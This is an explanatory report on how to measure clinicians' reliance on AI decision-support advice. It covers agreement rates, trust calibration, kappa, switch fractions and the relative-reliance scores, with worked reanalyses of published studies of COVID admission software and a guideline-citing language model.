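# High clinician agreement with AI advice: how to tell sound judgement from over-reliance

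## Agreement, reliance, trust and calibration: what each word means

Clinical decision-support software advises a doctor or nurse about an individual patient, for example by suggesting a diagnosis or drug dose, or by warning that the patient is getting worse. In many newer systems the advice comes from a machine-learning model, a program that derives its rules from the records of past patients. The clinician still makes the decision. To learn how people use such a system, hospitals and researchers often start by counting how often clinicians' decisions match the advice, because that is the easiest thing to measure. A high count may mean that clinicians recognise good advice, that they reached the same answer on their own, or that they are deferring to the machine. Many of the terms for distinguishing these cases come from research on pilots, ships' crews and plant operators, and some changed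 meaning when they were adopted in medicine.

### One decision about one patient

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with a chest infection. Software processes the patient's age, medical history, blood tests and chest X-ray and displays either "admit" or "discharge". The clinician then decides. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) studied a real system of this kind at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, which uses much the same data to predict whether a COVID-19 patient needs a hospital bed or can go home.

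A clinician's *initial decision* is the one she makes before seeing the advice, and her *final decision* is the one she makes afterwards. The *agreement rate* is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the advice, for whatever reason. If she sees advice on 100 patients and her final decision matches it for 90 of them, the rate is 90%. The calculation does not include her initial decisions or the quality of the advice.

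To answer that question, an evaluator needs a *reference standard*, the answer that counts as correct when scoring advice and decisions. In Pavia, the standard was whether the hospital had admitted the patient during the pandemic, which shows what other doctors did but doesn't prove they were right.

*Reliance* is the influence of the advice on the decision. It is a behaviour, seen in the difference between what the clinician decided and what she would have decided alone. If she would have sent the patient home but admits him because the software advises it, she has relied on the software. If she was going to admit him anyway, she agrees with the software but shows no visible reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that researchers cannot infer reliance when the initial decision and the advice coincide. Such cases can make up most of the data. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis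 of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosing ear disease from images had reached the AI's diagnosis on their own in 801 of 1,300 assessments. The usual scores for reliance (relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance and, for numerical estimates, weight of advice) therefore all start from a recorded initial decision.

### Four clinicians, one record

Suppose the software advises admission, admission is also the correct answer by the reference standard, and four clinicians each see this patient and admit.

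Dr Adeyemi examined the patient and decided on admission before the software advised it. Dr Brandt was leaning towards discharge, but after seeing the advice she rechecked the X-ray and blood results, found something she had underrated, and changed her mind. Dr Costa clicked "accept" without opening the chart. Dr Dunne thought the software was poor and would have discharged the patient, but he did not want to have to explain a discharge against its advice if the patient came back worse.

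| Clinician | Decision without the advice | What the advice did | Trust in the system | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adeyemi | Admit | Nothing | Unknown | Agreed, correct |
| Brandt | Discharge | Prompted a check that persuaded her | Enough to look again | Agreed, correct |
| Costa | Never formed one | Supplied the decision | Perhaps high, perhaps he was just busy | Agreed, correct |
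| Dunne | Discharge | Made discharge feel risky to him | Low | Agreed, correct |

The example is invented, but real physicians also agree with AI in different ways. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians to think aloud while deciding on treatment for difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, usually with some form of AI information on the screen. The most common form of agreement was Confirmation, in which the physician already had an assessment or plan and the AI's output matched it. Acceptance, in which a physician had no plan yet and adopted the AI's, was less common. In many other cases, physicians agreed with the AI but denied that it had influenced them at all. These are self-reports, and people can be wrong about what influenced them. Thinking aloud in front of a researcher also probably discourages behaviour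 like Dr Costa's, so the study is better evidence that agreement like Adeyemi's is common than that agreement like Costa's is rare.

Checking who opened the AI's explanation would not settle the matter either. A clinician interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of HIV care, expected to click on the explanation only when the AI's risk estimate clashed with their own impression of the patient. With that habit, Dr Adeyemi would leave the explanation unopened, just as Dr Costa does. Three of the 20 health professionals in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025) raised a worry like Dr Dunne's, about the medicolegal consequences of not following an AI recommendation.

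### Trust as an attitude

Dr Dunne relies on a system he does not trust. The standard account, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. This review of research on trust between people and trust in machines defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Earlier authors had used the word for an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the risky act itself. Lee and See separated these meanings using a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances permit.

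Factors other than trust also affect whether clinicians intend to rely on software and whether they do. An emergency doctor may believe that the software has a good record, trust it and intend to consult it, but never open it because the waiting room is full. Other factors can also increase reliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk among the reasons, other than trust, that people rely on a system.

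Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, cite experiments in which operators' ratings of their own trust predicted well how often they used a tool. But in their own case study, of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, they found that the software biased some readers' decisions and could do so even when readers reported mistrusting it. In Pavia, two of the ten clinicians said in a questionnaire that they were sceptical about AI, yet both agreed with 90% of its predictions, slightly above the group's average of 86%. So professed scepticism does not guarantee a low agreement rate, though two people judging ten cases each is very little data. Bergomi and colleagues also recorded no decisions from before the advice, so the pair may have reached the same answers without it.

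*Calibration*, for Lee and See, is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Lee and See also define *resolution*, which is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose the admission software is right for 95 in 100 younger patients but only 60 in 100 frail elderly ones (the figures are invented). A clinician who trusts it about equally for both groups has poor resolution, even if her overall trust suits its overall accuracy. A third property, *specificity*, is how far trust is tied to particular functions of a system rather than to the system as a whole, and how quickly it responds to changes in performance. For instance, a clinician's trust might take months to adjust after the hospital replaces its X-ray equipment and the software starts making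 more mistakes.

Later writers often use the phrase *trust calibration* to cover all of this. This report also uses it broadly, to mean the degree to which trust, and the reliance it leads to, rises and falls with the quality of the advice.

To calibrate her trust in software, a clinician needs to know more than its track record. Lee and See distinguish information about performance (how often the software has been right), process (how it arrives at its output, and whether that method suits this patient) and purpose (what its designers built it to do). A doctor who knows only that the software has done well so far won't know when she is using it on a kind of patient its designers never had in mind.

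Few studies of clinicians measure calibration. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found 57 that measured trust explicitly. Of those, 41 used self-reports such as survey scales, 17 observed behaviour, and 6 used calibration metrics; some used more than one method. The reviewers warn against taking a rise in reported trust as evidence of well-calibrated reliance.

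### Too much reliance and too little

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley divided human dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse and disuse have become the usual names for two opposite ways people can fail with automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring properly or can bias their decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, often after too many false alarms. Abuse is a fault of designers and managers, who automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people working with it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours because its navigation system had malfunctioned, and ran aground after the crew failed to intervene. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

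In research on AI advice, the corresponding terms are *over-reliance*, being influenced by advice more than its quality warrants, and *under-reliance*, being influenced by it less than its quality warrants. Researchers usually test for both in individual cases. A doctor has over-relied if she correctly planned to admit a patient but sent the patient home after the AI advised discharge. She has under-relied if she wrongly planned to discharge the patient and did so even though the AI advised admission.

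If the doctor and the software both favoured discharge from the start, and the patient needed a bed, the result is an *accepted error*: a final decision that matches wrong advice, whether or not the advice caused it. By the test just given, it is not over-reliance, because the doctor did not abandon a different judgement. Researchers do not agree on this usage. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, examined 22 experiments. Ten took the "traditional" view that any acceptance of wrong advice is over-reliance. Another ten took the narrower view and excluded cases where the human and machine agreed from the start. Two papers can therefore report different amounts of over-reliance for the same behaviour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that no single acceptance rate has become standard, and that some researchers call reliance excessive when people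 accept advice more often than the system is right, or when they accept wrong advice more often than correct advice.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Alberdi and colleagues trace the phrase to Mosier and colleagues, who observed pilots in a simulated flight. Skitka and colleagues then gave students similar monitoring tasks, with an automated aid and a set of other instruments. The experimenters told them that the instruments were completely reliable and the aid was not. Many made errors of commission, following the aid even when it was wrong and the instruments contradicted it. Students also made errors of omission, missing a problem because the aid had not flagged it.

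Over-reliance describes what happened in a case, whereas automation bias is a disposition that may explain it. Either can occur without the other. Dr Costa may well be showing automation bias on a day when it does no harm. Conversely, Alberdi and colleagues argue that a tool can make decisions worse without anyone deferring to it, for example when false prompts take up so much time and attention that the user never finishes searching the image. They also cite the psychologist Neville Moray, who objects to the related term "complacency" because it implies the operator is at fault when the fault often lies in the tool.

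### Compliance and reliance in alarm research

Research on warning systems gives two of these words a different sense. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) separated two responses to an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance, as Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler word it in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, is the tendency to refrain from action as long as no alert comes. A nurse who goes to the bedside when the monitor sounds is complying, and one who stays at the desk because the monitor is silent is relying on it. Alberdi and colleagues specify that the person must hold back because of the silence and "not merely coincidentally".

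The split between compliance and reliance was meant to match the two mistakes an alarm can make. False alarms should reduce compliance, and missed events should reduce reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students who had to keep a cursor on a moving target while also watching a gauge, most of them with an alarm to help with the gauge. One group's alarm went off falsely in 32 of 80 trials. These students complied less, as expected. But their reliance fell too, because they tracked the target worse than students with a perfect alarm while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge themselves.

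Admission software is never silent in this way, since it produces "admit" or "discharge" for every patient. Papers on clinical AI, including the one by Bergomi and colleagues, commonly use "compliance" for plain agreement. Here, too, "compliance" means the agreement rate, while "reliance" means the influence of the advice.

### The clinician as safeguard

These distinctions matter partly because regulators depend on clinicians to catch bad advice. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, as Strong and colleagues note. In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on the exemption. *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, sets out one condition, that the software should enable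 a professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. The FDA guidance also warns that automation bias can lead clinicians to over-rely on software, especially when time is short, according to *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a summary by the law firm AGG.

Clinicians want to judge AI advice for themselves, but many fear that staff will stop doing so. The acute-care staff interviewed for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026) insisted on being able to override a tool, and one nurse reported trusting AI "only 50%" and still going through the reasoning each time. In the international survey *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals* (2026), 81.4% of respondents feared that staff would come to accept AI recommendations without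 reflection.

A high agreement rate can reflect either sound judgement or over-reliance. Clinicians will rarely overrule a system if they check every recommendation and it is rarely wrong, or if they have stopped checking. Researchers interpret the rate both ways. Strong and colleagues count higher acceptance and fewer overrides among the positive changes in clinicians' behaviour. Bergomi and colleagues took their 86% agreement as a sign of automation bias because they had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. A hospital looking at its own log would not have that evidence.

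## Why an agreement rate cannot show whether trust is calibrated

If clinicians' trust is calibrated, they should follow the software's advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong. But the agreement rate counts both kinds of case together, so clinicians who catch every error can have the same rate as clinicians who catch none.

### Two acceptance rates in one number

Suppose the admission software advises on 100 patients and is correct for 80 of them by the reference standard. A doctor's final decisions match 76 of the 80 correct recommendations and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Her agreement rate is 84%, but she has accepted 95% of the correct advice and 40% of the wrong advice. In general,

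A = p·c + (1 − p)·w

where A is the agreement rate, p is the AI's accuracy, c is the share of correct advice that the clinician accepts, and w is the share of wrong advice that she accepts. "Accepts" means only that her final decision matches the advice.

Calibrated trust should produce a gap between how often a clinician agrees with correct advice (c) and how often she agrees with wrong advice (w). If the gap is zero, she accepts wrong advice as readily as correct advice. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring calibration with a curve that plots how often people rely on an AI against how often it is correct, and c and w are a crude, two-point version of that curve. But a wide gap doesn't prove that trust is calibrated, because a good doctor who ignores the software will also match most of its correct advice and little of its wrong advice.

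*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice based on several types of data, reports enough detail to calculate how often participants accepted correct advice and how often they accepted wrong advice. The AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, a total of 30.5%, so their agreement rate was 69.5%. They accepted correct advice in 54.2% of all trials, which is 72% of the trials where the AI was right, and wrong advice in 15.3%, which is 61% of the trials where it was wrong. The gap between the two acceptance rates is only 11 points. Nobody could calculate that gap from the agreement rate and the AI's accuracy alone, because those two figures are compatible with any acceptance rate for wrong advice (w) from 0 to 100%.

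In the same experiment, changing how the advice appeared on the screen affected how often people followed it but not how well they told correct advice from wrong. So a hospital that sees its agreement rate rise after a redesign can't conclude that calibration has improved or worsened.

### What the rate can rule out

An evaluator who knows A and p has one equation with two unknowns. Rearranging it gives w = (A − p·c) / (1 − p). The only other constraint is that c and w must each lie between 0 and 100%. The value of w is lowest when as many of the clinician's agreements as possible fall on correct advice, and highest when as few as possible do. This gives the bounds

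max(0, (A − p) / (1 − p)) ≤ w ≤ min(1, A / (1 − p)).

A clinician who agrees with the AI more often than it is right must have accepted some wrong advice, because there isn't enough correct advice to account for all her agreements. If she agrees no more often than the AI is right, she may not have accepted any wrong advice.

For an agreement rate of 86%, the bounds work out as follows. The lowest w in each row goes with the highest c.

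| AI accuracy | Correct advice accepted (c) | Wrong advice accepted (w) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72–100% | 72–100% |
| 70% | 80–100% | 53–100% |
| 80% | 83–100% | 30–100% |
| 90% | 84–96% | 0–100% |
| 95% | 85–91% | 0–100% |

The more accurate the AI, the less an evaluator can learn from a given agreement rate about how clinicians respond to its errors. If a clinician agrees with 86 of 100 recommendations and only 50 are correct, she must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones (72%). If 95 are correct, she could have reached the same 86 agreements by rejecting all five wrong recommendations and nine correct ones, or by accepting all five wrong ones and rejecting 14 correct ones.

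*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows how the accuracy of final decisions can vary at the same agreement rate. In its example, an AI gives ten yes/no recommendations, seven of them correct, and a person follows seven of the ten, an agreement rate of 70%. If the person follows the seven correct ones, all ten final decisions are right. If the person follows all three wrong recommendations and four of the correct ones, only four final decisions are right. Someone who followed seven without being able to tell correct advice from wrong would get 58% right on average.

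Schoeffer and colleagues suggest treating agreement above the AI's accuracy as over-reliance and agreement below it as under-reliance. By that standard, a clinician who agrees with a 95%-accurate AI 86% of the time under-relies on it, even if she accepted all of its errors. The standard concerns only the amount of agreement, which they distinguish from its quality. The amount is still informative. Their analysis shows that, for yes/no decisions, a clinician who agrees with a 95%-accurate AI less than 90% of the time must end up less accurate than the AI alone. At 86% agreement, at most 91% of her final decisions can be correct.

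Very high agreement can also show that clinicians are accepting some of the AI's errors. If they agree 98% of the time with an AI that is 95% accurate, they have accepted at least 60% of its errors. But this inference depends heavily on knowing the AI's accuracy. If the AI is 99% accurate, clinicians could agree with it 98% of the time without accepting any errors. A hospital may have an accuracy figure from the developer's tests, but that figure may not hold for its own patients, and checking it requires a reference standard for local cases.

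### Agreement without influence

A clinician who never looks at the AI's advice will still agree with much of it. Suppose the clinician and the AI each answer a yes/no question correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%. With only two possible answers, they also agree when both are wrong, so they agree in 82% of cases. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), a comparison of human vision with image-recognition networks, gives the general formula p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. With more than two possible answers, they may give different wrong answers, and the agreement rate falls slightly.

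If the AI is 95% accurate and the clinician 90%, the formula gives 86%. So a clinician who had covered up the advice with a sticky note could have the same agreement rate as colleagues who used it well or badly. Here are four invented clinicians, all with 86% agreement and all using this AI:

| Clinician | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
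| Never sees the advice; is right 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Accepts 86% of the advice at random | 86% | 86% | 82% |
| Rejects all the wrong advice and some of the correct | 91% | 0% | 91% |
| Accepts all the wrong advice and rejects some of the correct | 85% | 100% | 81% |

In practice, a clinician's errors and the software's are probably related, because both work from much the same record and an atypical blood result can mislead either. Shared errors raise the agreement rate. Two readers who are each 90% accurate agree 80% of the time if they never err on the same patient, 90% if half of their errors coincide, and 100% if all of them do. In the middle case, the clinician's decisions match half of the software's wrong advice even if she has seen none of it, so these matches count as accepted errors although none is due to reliance.

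The overlap between human and machine errors has to be measured for each task. Geirhos and colleagues showed people and neural networks the same altered pictures of everyday objects. People tended to misidentify the same pictures as other people, and networks the same pictures as other networks, but the overlap between people and networks was close to chance in two of the three experiments. Those networks are old and the task was far from medicine, so the result is mainly a warning against assuming an overlap. Software trained on doctors' past decisions is more likely to repeat doctors' errors.

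Researchers know about this problem, but many still report the agreement rate. Raees and Papangelis found it in eight of the 22 experiments they examined, often alongside the *switch fraction*, which is how often people change their initial answer to match the AI. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) had 249 people solve logic problems before and after seeing advice, and calculated the switch fraction only from cases of initial disagreement. People with the same agreement rate can have very different switch fractions. A clinician who initially matches the advice on 82 of 100 patients and switches on four of the other 18 reaches 86% agreement with a switch fraction of 22%. If she initially matches on 50 and switches on 36 of the other 50, she also reaches 86% agreement, but her switch fraction is 72%.

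### What Cohen's kappa corrects

The usual statistical correction for chance agreement is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022) quotes his reasoning that "a certain amount of agreement is to be expected by chance". Suppose a doctor and a program each discharge 90% of patients, picking them at random. They will both say "discharge" for 81% of patients and both say "admit" for 1%, so they will agree 82% of the time without either knowing anything about the patients. Kappa removes this kind of agreement:

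κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each party gives each answer. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes the result as the proportion of agreement that remains after removing chance agreement. Perfect agreement scores 1, and the two random deciders score 0.

Kappa does not remove the agreement that arises because both parties are competent. If half of the patients need a bed, the two independent readers who are each 90% accurate will each say "admit" half the time. The agreement expected by chance is then 50%, the observed agreement is 82%, and kappa is 0.64. The readers agree more often than chance only because both can recognise which patients need a bed, not because either has influenced the other.

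Kappa also depends on the mix of patients. If only 10% need a bed, the same two readers still agree 82% of the time, but kappa drops to 0.39. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), a critical comparison of kappa with other agreement measures, notes that kappa underestimates agreement when one answer is much more common than the other.

Geirhos and colleagues use a version of kappa that does correct for competence. They apply it to whether each answer was right or wrong, instead of to the answers themselves, so the expected agreement comes from the two accuracies. For the two independent readers, expected and observed agreement are both 82%, so kappa is 0. However, shared errors can still raise kappa when neither reader influences the other. If half of the readers' errors coincide, observed agreement rises to 90% and kappa to 0.44.

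The readers in the example copied nothing, so their 0.44 is not the share of answers that the clinician copied from the AI. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove that the score equals that share under a model in which two equally accurate deciders answer independently except when one copies the other. The example breaks the model's assumption of independence because the same patients mislead both readers. Klein and colleagues also show that the score is zero whenever exactly one of the parties makes no errors, however accurate the other is. The score is also noisy. In their simulations, the 95% confidence interval still spanned about 0.2 with 400 trials, far more cases than most clinicians judge in a study.

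### 86% agreement in Pavia

Bergomi and colleagues set out to compare explanations of AI predictions, and the agreement rate was a secondary result. Ten experienced clinicians volunteered, five from emergency medicine and five from infectious diseases, and the researchers paired them across the two specialties. After a training video, each clinician judged ten past COVID-19 patients, the same ten as their partner, which made 50 patients and 100 assessments in all.

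For each patient, the clinician saw the data that the software had used, its prediction ("hospital" or "home") and three explanations. One came from a Bayesian network, a type of model that people can inspect directly. The other two explained a more opaque model. SHAP lists how strongly each feature pushed the prediction and in which direction, and AraucanaXAI produces a small decision tree. After rating all three explanations, the clinician said whether she agreed with the prediction overall. The first five predictions were correct and the last five were wrong. The clinicians knew that some would be wrong, but not which ones.

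Clinicians agreed with the AI 86% of the time on average, and individual rates ranged from 70% to 100%. Bergomi and colleagues concluded that "clinicians are relying too much on the predictions".

Because half of the predictions were wrong, the agreement rate sets a useful minimum for how often the clinicians accepted wrong ones. Even if they agreed with the prediction in all 50 assessments where it was correct, they must also have agreed in at least 36 of the 50 (72%) where it was wrong. The clinician who agreed with everything accepted all five errors, and even one with 70% agreement must have accepted at least two. At most 64 of the 100 answers matched what the hospital had done. Whatever their reasons for agreeing, these clinicians were a weak safeguard against predictions that differed from the hospital's own decisions.

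In this design, the AI was right exactly half the time, so a clinician who answered independently, with unrelated errors, would agree with it 50% of the time on average, however skilled she was. The 86% agreement rate therefore needs another explanation. Either the predictions and explanations swayed the clinicians, or the clinicians and the software tended to depart from the hospital's decisions on the same patients. Bergomi and colleagues favour the first explanation, but without the clinicians' initial decisions they cannot exclude the second.

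There are good reasons to take the second seriously. The clinicians saw only the software's own inputs, and one named the lack of face-to-face contact with the patient as a limitation. By choosing patients whom the software had misclassified, the researchers probably also chose patients with misleading data. Two clinicians thought aloud during the task, and their comments suggested that the misclassified cases were much harder than the others and probably borderline. Bergomi and colleagues accept that agreement in an ambiguous case carries less weight than agreement with a clear mistake. They did not ask the clinicians how difficult each case was or how confident they felt.

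Some of the "wrong" predictions may not have been wrong, because the reference standard was only what the hospital had done. If doctors sent a patient home only because the ward was full, the software's advice to admit counted as wrong, and so did every clinician's agreement with it. Nobody knows how many cases were like this.

The order of the cases also matters. The researchers put the correct predictions first so that early errors would not turn the clinicians against the system. By the sixth patient, each clinician had therefore seen five correct predictions in a row, which may have made her more willing to accept the next five. That would be real over-reliance, but the order would have encouraged it, and in ordinary use errors do not all come at the end. However, the warning that some predictions were wrong should have made the clinicians more careful than they would be on a ward.

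Bergomi and colleagues also suggest that explanations may promote over-reliance. Their agreement figure cannot support this, because no clinician judged cases without explanations. It also cannot show which explanation was persuasive, because they asked about agreement only once, after showing all three. For two of the 50 patients, AraucanaXAI's tree did not reproduce the prediction it was meant to explain.

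Agreement tended to rise with years of experience, and it was lowest, at 70% to 80%, among the three clinicians who said they were familiar with AI. Senior doctors may have deferred more, or they may have shared a view of borderline patients that differed from the hospital's decisions at the time. With only ten cases per clinician, the evidence for either explanation is weak.

The two clinicians who thought aloud each agreed with 90% of the predictions, so they accepted at least four of the five wrong ones. They generally spent a reasonable time on those cases, and one looked at the patient data for longer when the prediction was wrong than when it was correct. This suggests they weren't clicking "agree" without thinking, although talking through a case would slow anyone down. After considering the evidence, they may have been persuaded by the software or reached the same answer themselves.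 Because the advice could have caused all of the group's accepted errors or none of them, Bergomi and colleagues recommend that future studies record decisions before and after each explanation.

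## Decisions recorded before and after the advice

Researchers usually measure reliance by asking for two decisions on each case, one before the advice appears and one after. This *sequential design* comes from experiments on how people take advice from each other, in which a "judge" makes an estimate, hears from an "advisor" and then estimates again. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used it. Only two of the 22 recruited people with relevant expertise, so the best evidence on clinicians comes from a small number of medical studies.

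### Three steps and eight patterns

The clinician first studies the case without the advice and records a decision. The software then shows its advice, and she records a second decision, which can be the same as the first. Nobody tells her whether either decision was correct. Because the same person is looking at the same case, a change between the two decisions is evidence that the advice influenced her.

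The initial decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong by the reference standard, which makes eight patterns. The codes below give the three in that order, with R for right and W for wrong. A doctor who planned to send a patient home, saw correct advice to admit him and then admitted him is a case of WRR. Raees and Papangelis compare three ways of classifying the patterns:

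| Pattern | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|
| WWW | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |
| WWR | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance |
| WRW | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| WRR | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| RWW | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
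| RWR | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| RRW | Under-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental under-reliance |
| RRR | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance |

Researchers who take the traditional view ignore the initial decision. The narrower appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, covers only the four patterns in which only the clinician or only the AI was right at the start. The dominance view, also from 2023, names every pattern, but some names are confusing. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" means that a clinician corrected her own mistake by following good advice, which is not over-reliance in the usual sense.

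The traditional and appropriateness views differ most over WWW, where the clinician was already wrong and the advice was also wrong. Most of the wrong advice that clinicians accept can fall into this pattern. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of the assisted readings, and in 93 of these the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist was also wrong without the AI. The traditional view counts all 93 as over-reliance, while the appropriateness view counts only the other 12.

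### Scoring the disagreements

The switch fraction is the simplest measure that uses the initial decision:

switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer / initial disagreements with the AI

It leaves out whether the AI was right. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) and *relative self-reliance* (RSR), the two scores that go with the appropriateness view, deal with good and bad advice separately. If each code stands for the number of decisions with that pattern, then

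RAIR = WRR / (WRR + WRW)

RSR = RWR / (RWR + RWW)

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often the clinician corrected a wrong first answer when the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often she kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong. A perfect user of advice would score 100% on both. Someone who always switched would score 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and someone who tossed a coin at every disagreement would score about 50% on each. Neither score is very informative without the other. Separating a clinician's general willingness to switch from her ability to judge advice requires further analysis using signal detection theory.

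For yes/no decisions, the three measures fit together:

switch fraction = q·RAIR + (1 − q)·(1 − RSR)

where q is the share of disagreements in which the AI was right. Like the agreement rate, the switch fraction therefore mixes the response to correct advice with the response to wrong advice.

Numerical estimates need a different measure, because people can move part of the way towards the advice. The *weight of advice* is

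(final estimate − initial estimate) / (AI's estimate − initial estimate)

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Suppose an expert's first estimate is 30% and the AI's is 50%. If her final estimate is 40%, she has moved halfway and the weight is 0.5. If it is 25%, she has moved away from the advice and the weight is −0.25. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, although moving halfway would generally be rational when the advice is well-intentioned and independent. (Readers who look up the formula in Raees and Papangelis will find it upside down in their appendix.)

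### When the first answer already matches the advice

None of these measures can use a case in which the initial decision and the advice are the same. The weight of advice, for example, divides by the difference between the two, which is then zero.

Dr Adeyemi had decided to admit the patient before the software advised it, and the advice changed nothing. She would also have recorded "admit" both before and after the advice if it had stopped her from reconsidering, or if it had made her so confident that she skipped a blood test she would otherwise have ordered.

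Asking clinicians how confident they are before and after the advice recovers some of this information. A doctor who becomes much surer of her answer when the AI agrees has probably given the advice some weight. But her decision hasn't changed, and her increased confidence doesn't show whether she would have changed it if the AI had disagreed.

### What 736 decisions contain

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of CORA, a language model that looks up passages in medical guidelines and a textbook and cites them with its answer. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their original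 choice.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. RAIR was 64.3% (110 of 171) and RSR was 64.6% (31 of 48). These published figures are enough to work out all eight patterns:

| Pattern | Decisions |
|---|---|
| WWW | 44 |
| WWR | 0 |
| WRW | 61 |
| WRR | 110 |
| RWW | 17 |
| RWR | 31 |
| RRW | 6 |
| RRR | 467 |

The reliance scores used only 219 of the 736 decisions (30%). In 171 of these, the physician was initially wrong and CORA was right, and in the other 48 the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. Both were right from the start in another 473 decisions, and both were wrong in the remaining 44. The questions had several wrong options, so the physician and CORA may also have disagreed in some of those 44, but the published counts do not separate these cases.

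The counts also show that final agreement was between 78% and 87%. Physicians finished with CORA's answer in the 577 cases where both were right, and may have done so in some or all of the 61 cases where CORA and the physician's final answer were both wrong. CORA was right in 644 cases, or 87.5%. Physicians gave a wrong final answer in 61 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, but an evaluator who knew only the agreement rate and CORA's accuracy could not have ruled out that they had rejected every wrong answer.

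Six of the 23 losses happened when CORA was right, so its answer is unlikely to have caused them. Without them, there were 110 corrections and 17 right answers lost after wrong advice, which raises the ratio in favour of the advice from almost five to one to 6.5 to one. Much of this advantage came from CORA's accuracy, not from the physicians' judgement. When only one of CORA's answer and the physician's first answer was right, it was CORA's 3.6 times as often. The rest came from the physicians, who switched in 64% of the cases where switching would help and abandoned their answer in 35% of the cases where it would hurt. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but copying CORA every time would have given them 644 right answers instead of 608.

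### Citations that seemed to support the answer

Chanda and colleagues then divided the disagreements according to whether the physician had judged at least one cited passage to support CORA's answer.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | None judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected own mistake when CORA was right (RAIR) | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

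Physicians who thought the citations supported CORA's answer were much more likely to change their minds, whether or not CORA was right. This worked reasonably well as a rule of thumb. In a separate analysis of 192 questions that three physicians had each rated, CORA was right on 93% of those where a majority saw support and 66% of the rest. But when a passage on the right disease or drug seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

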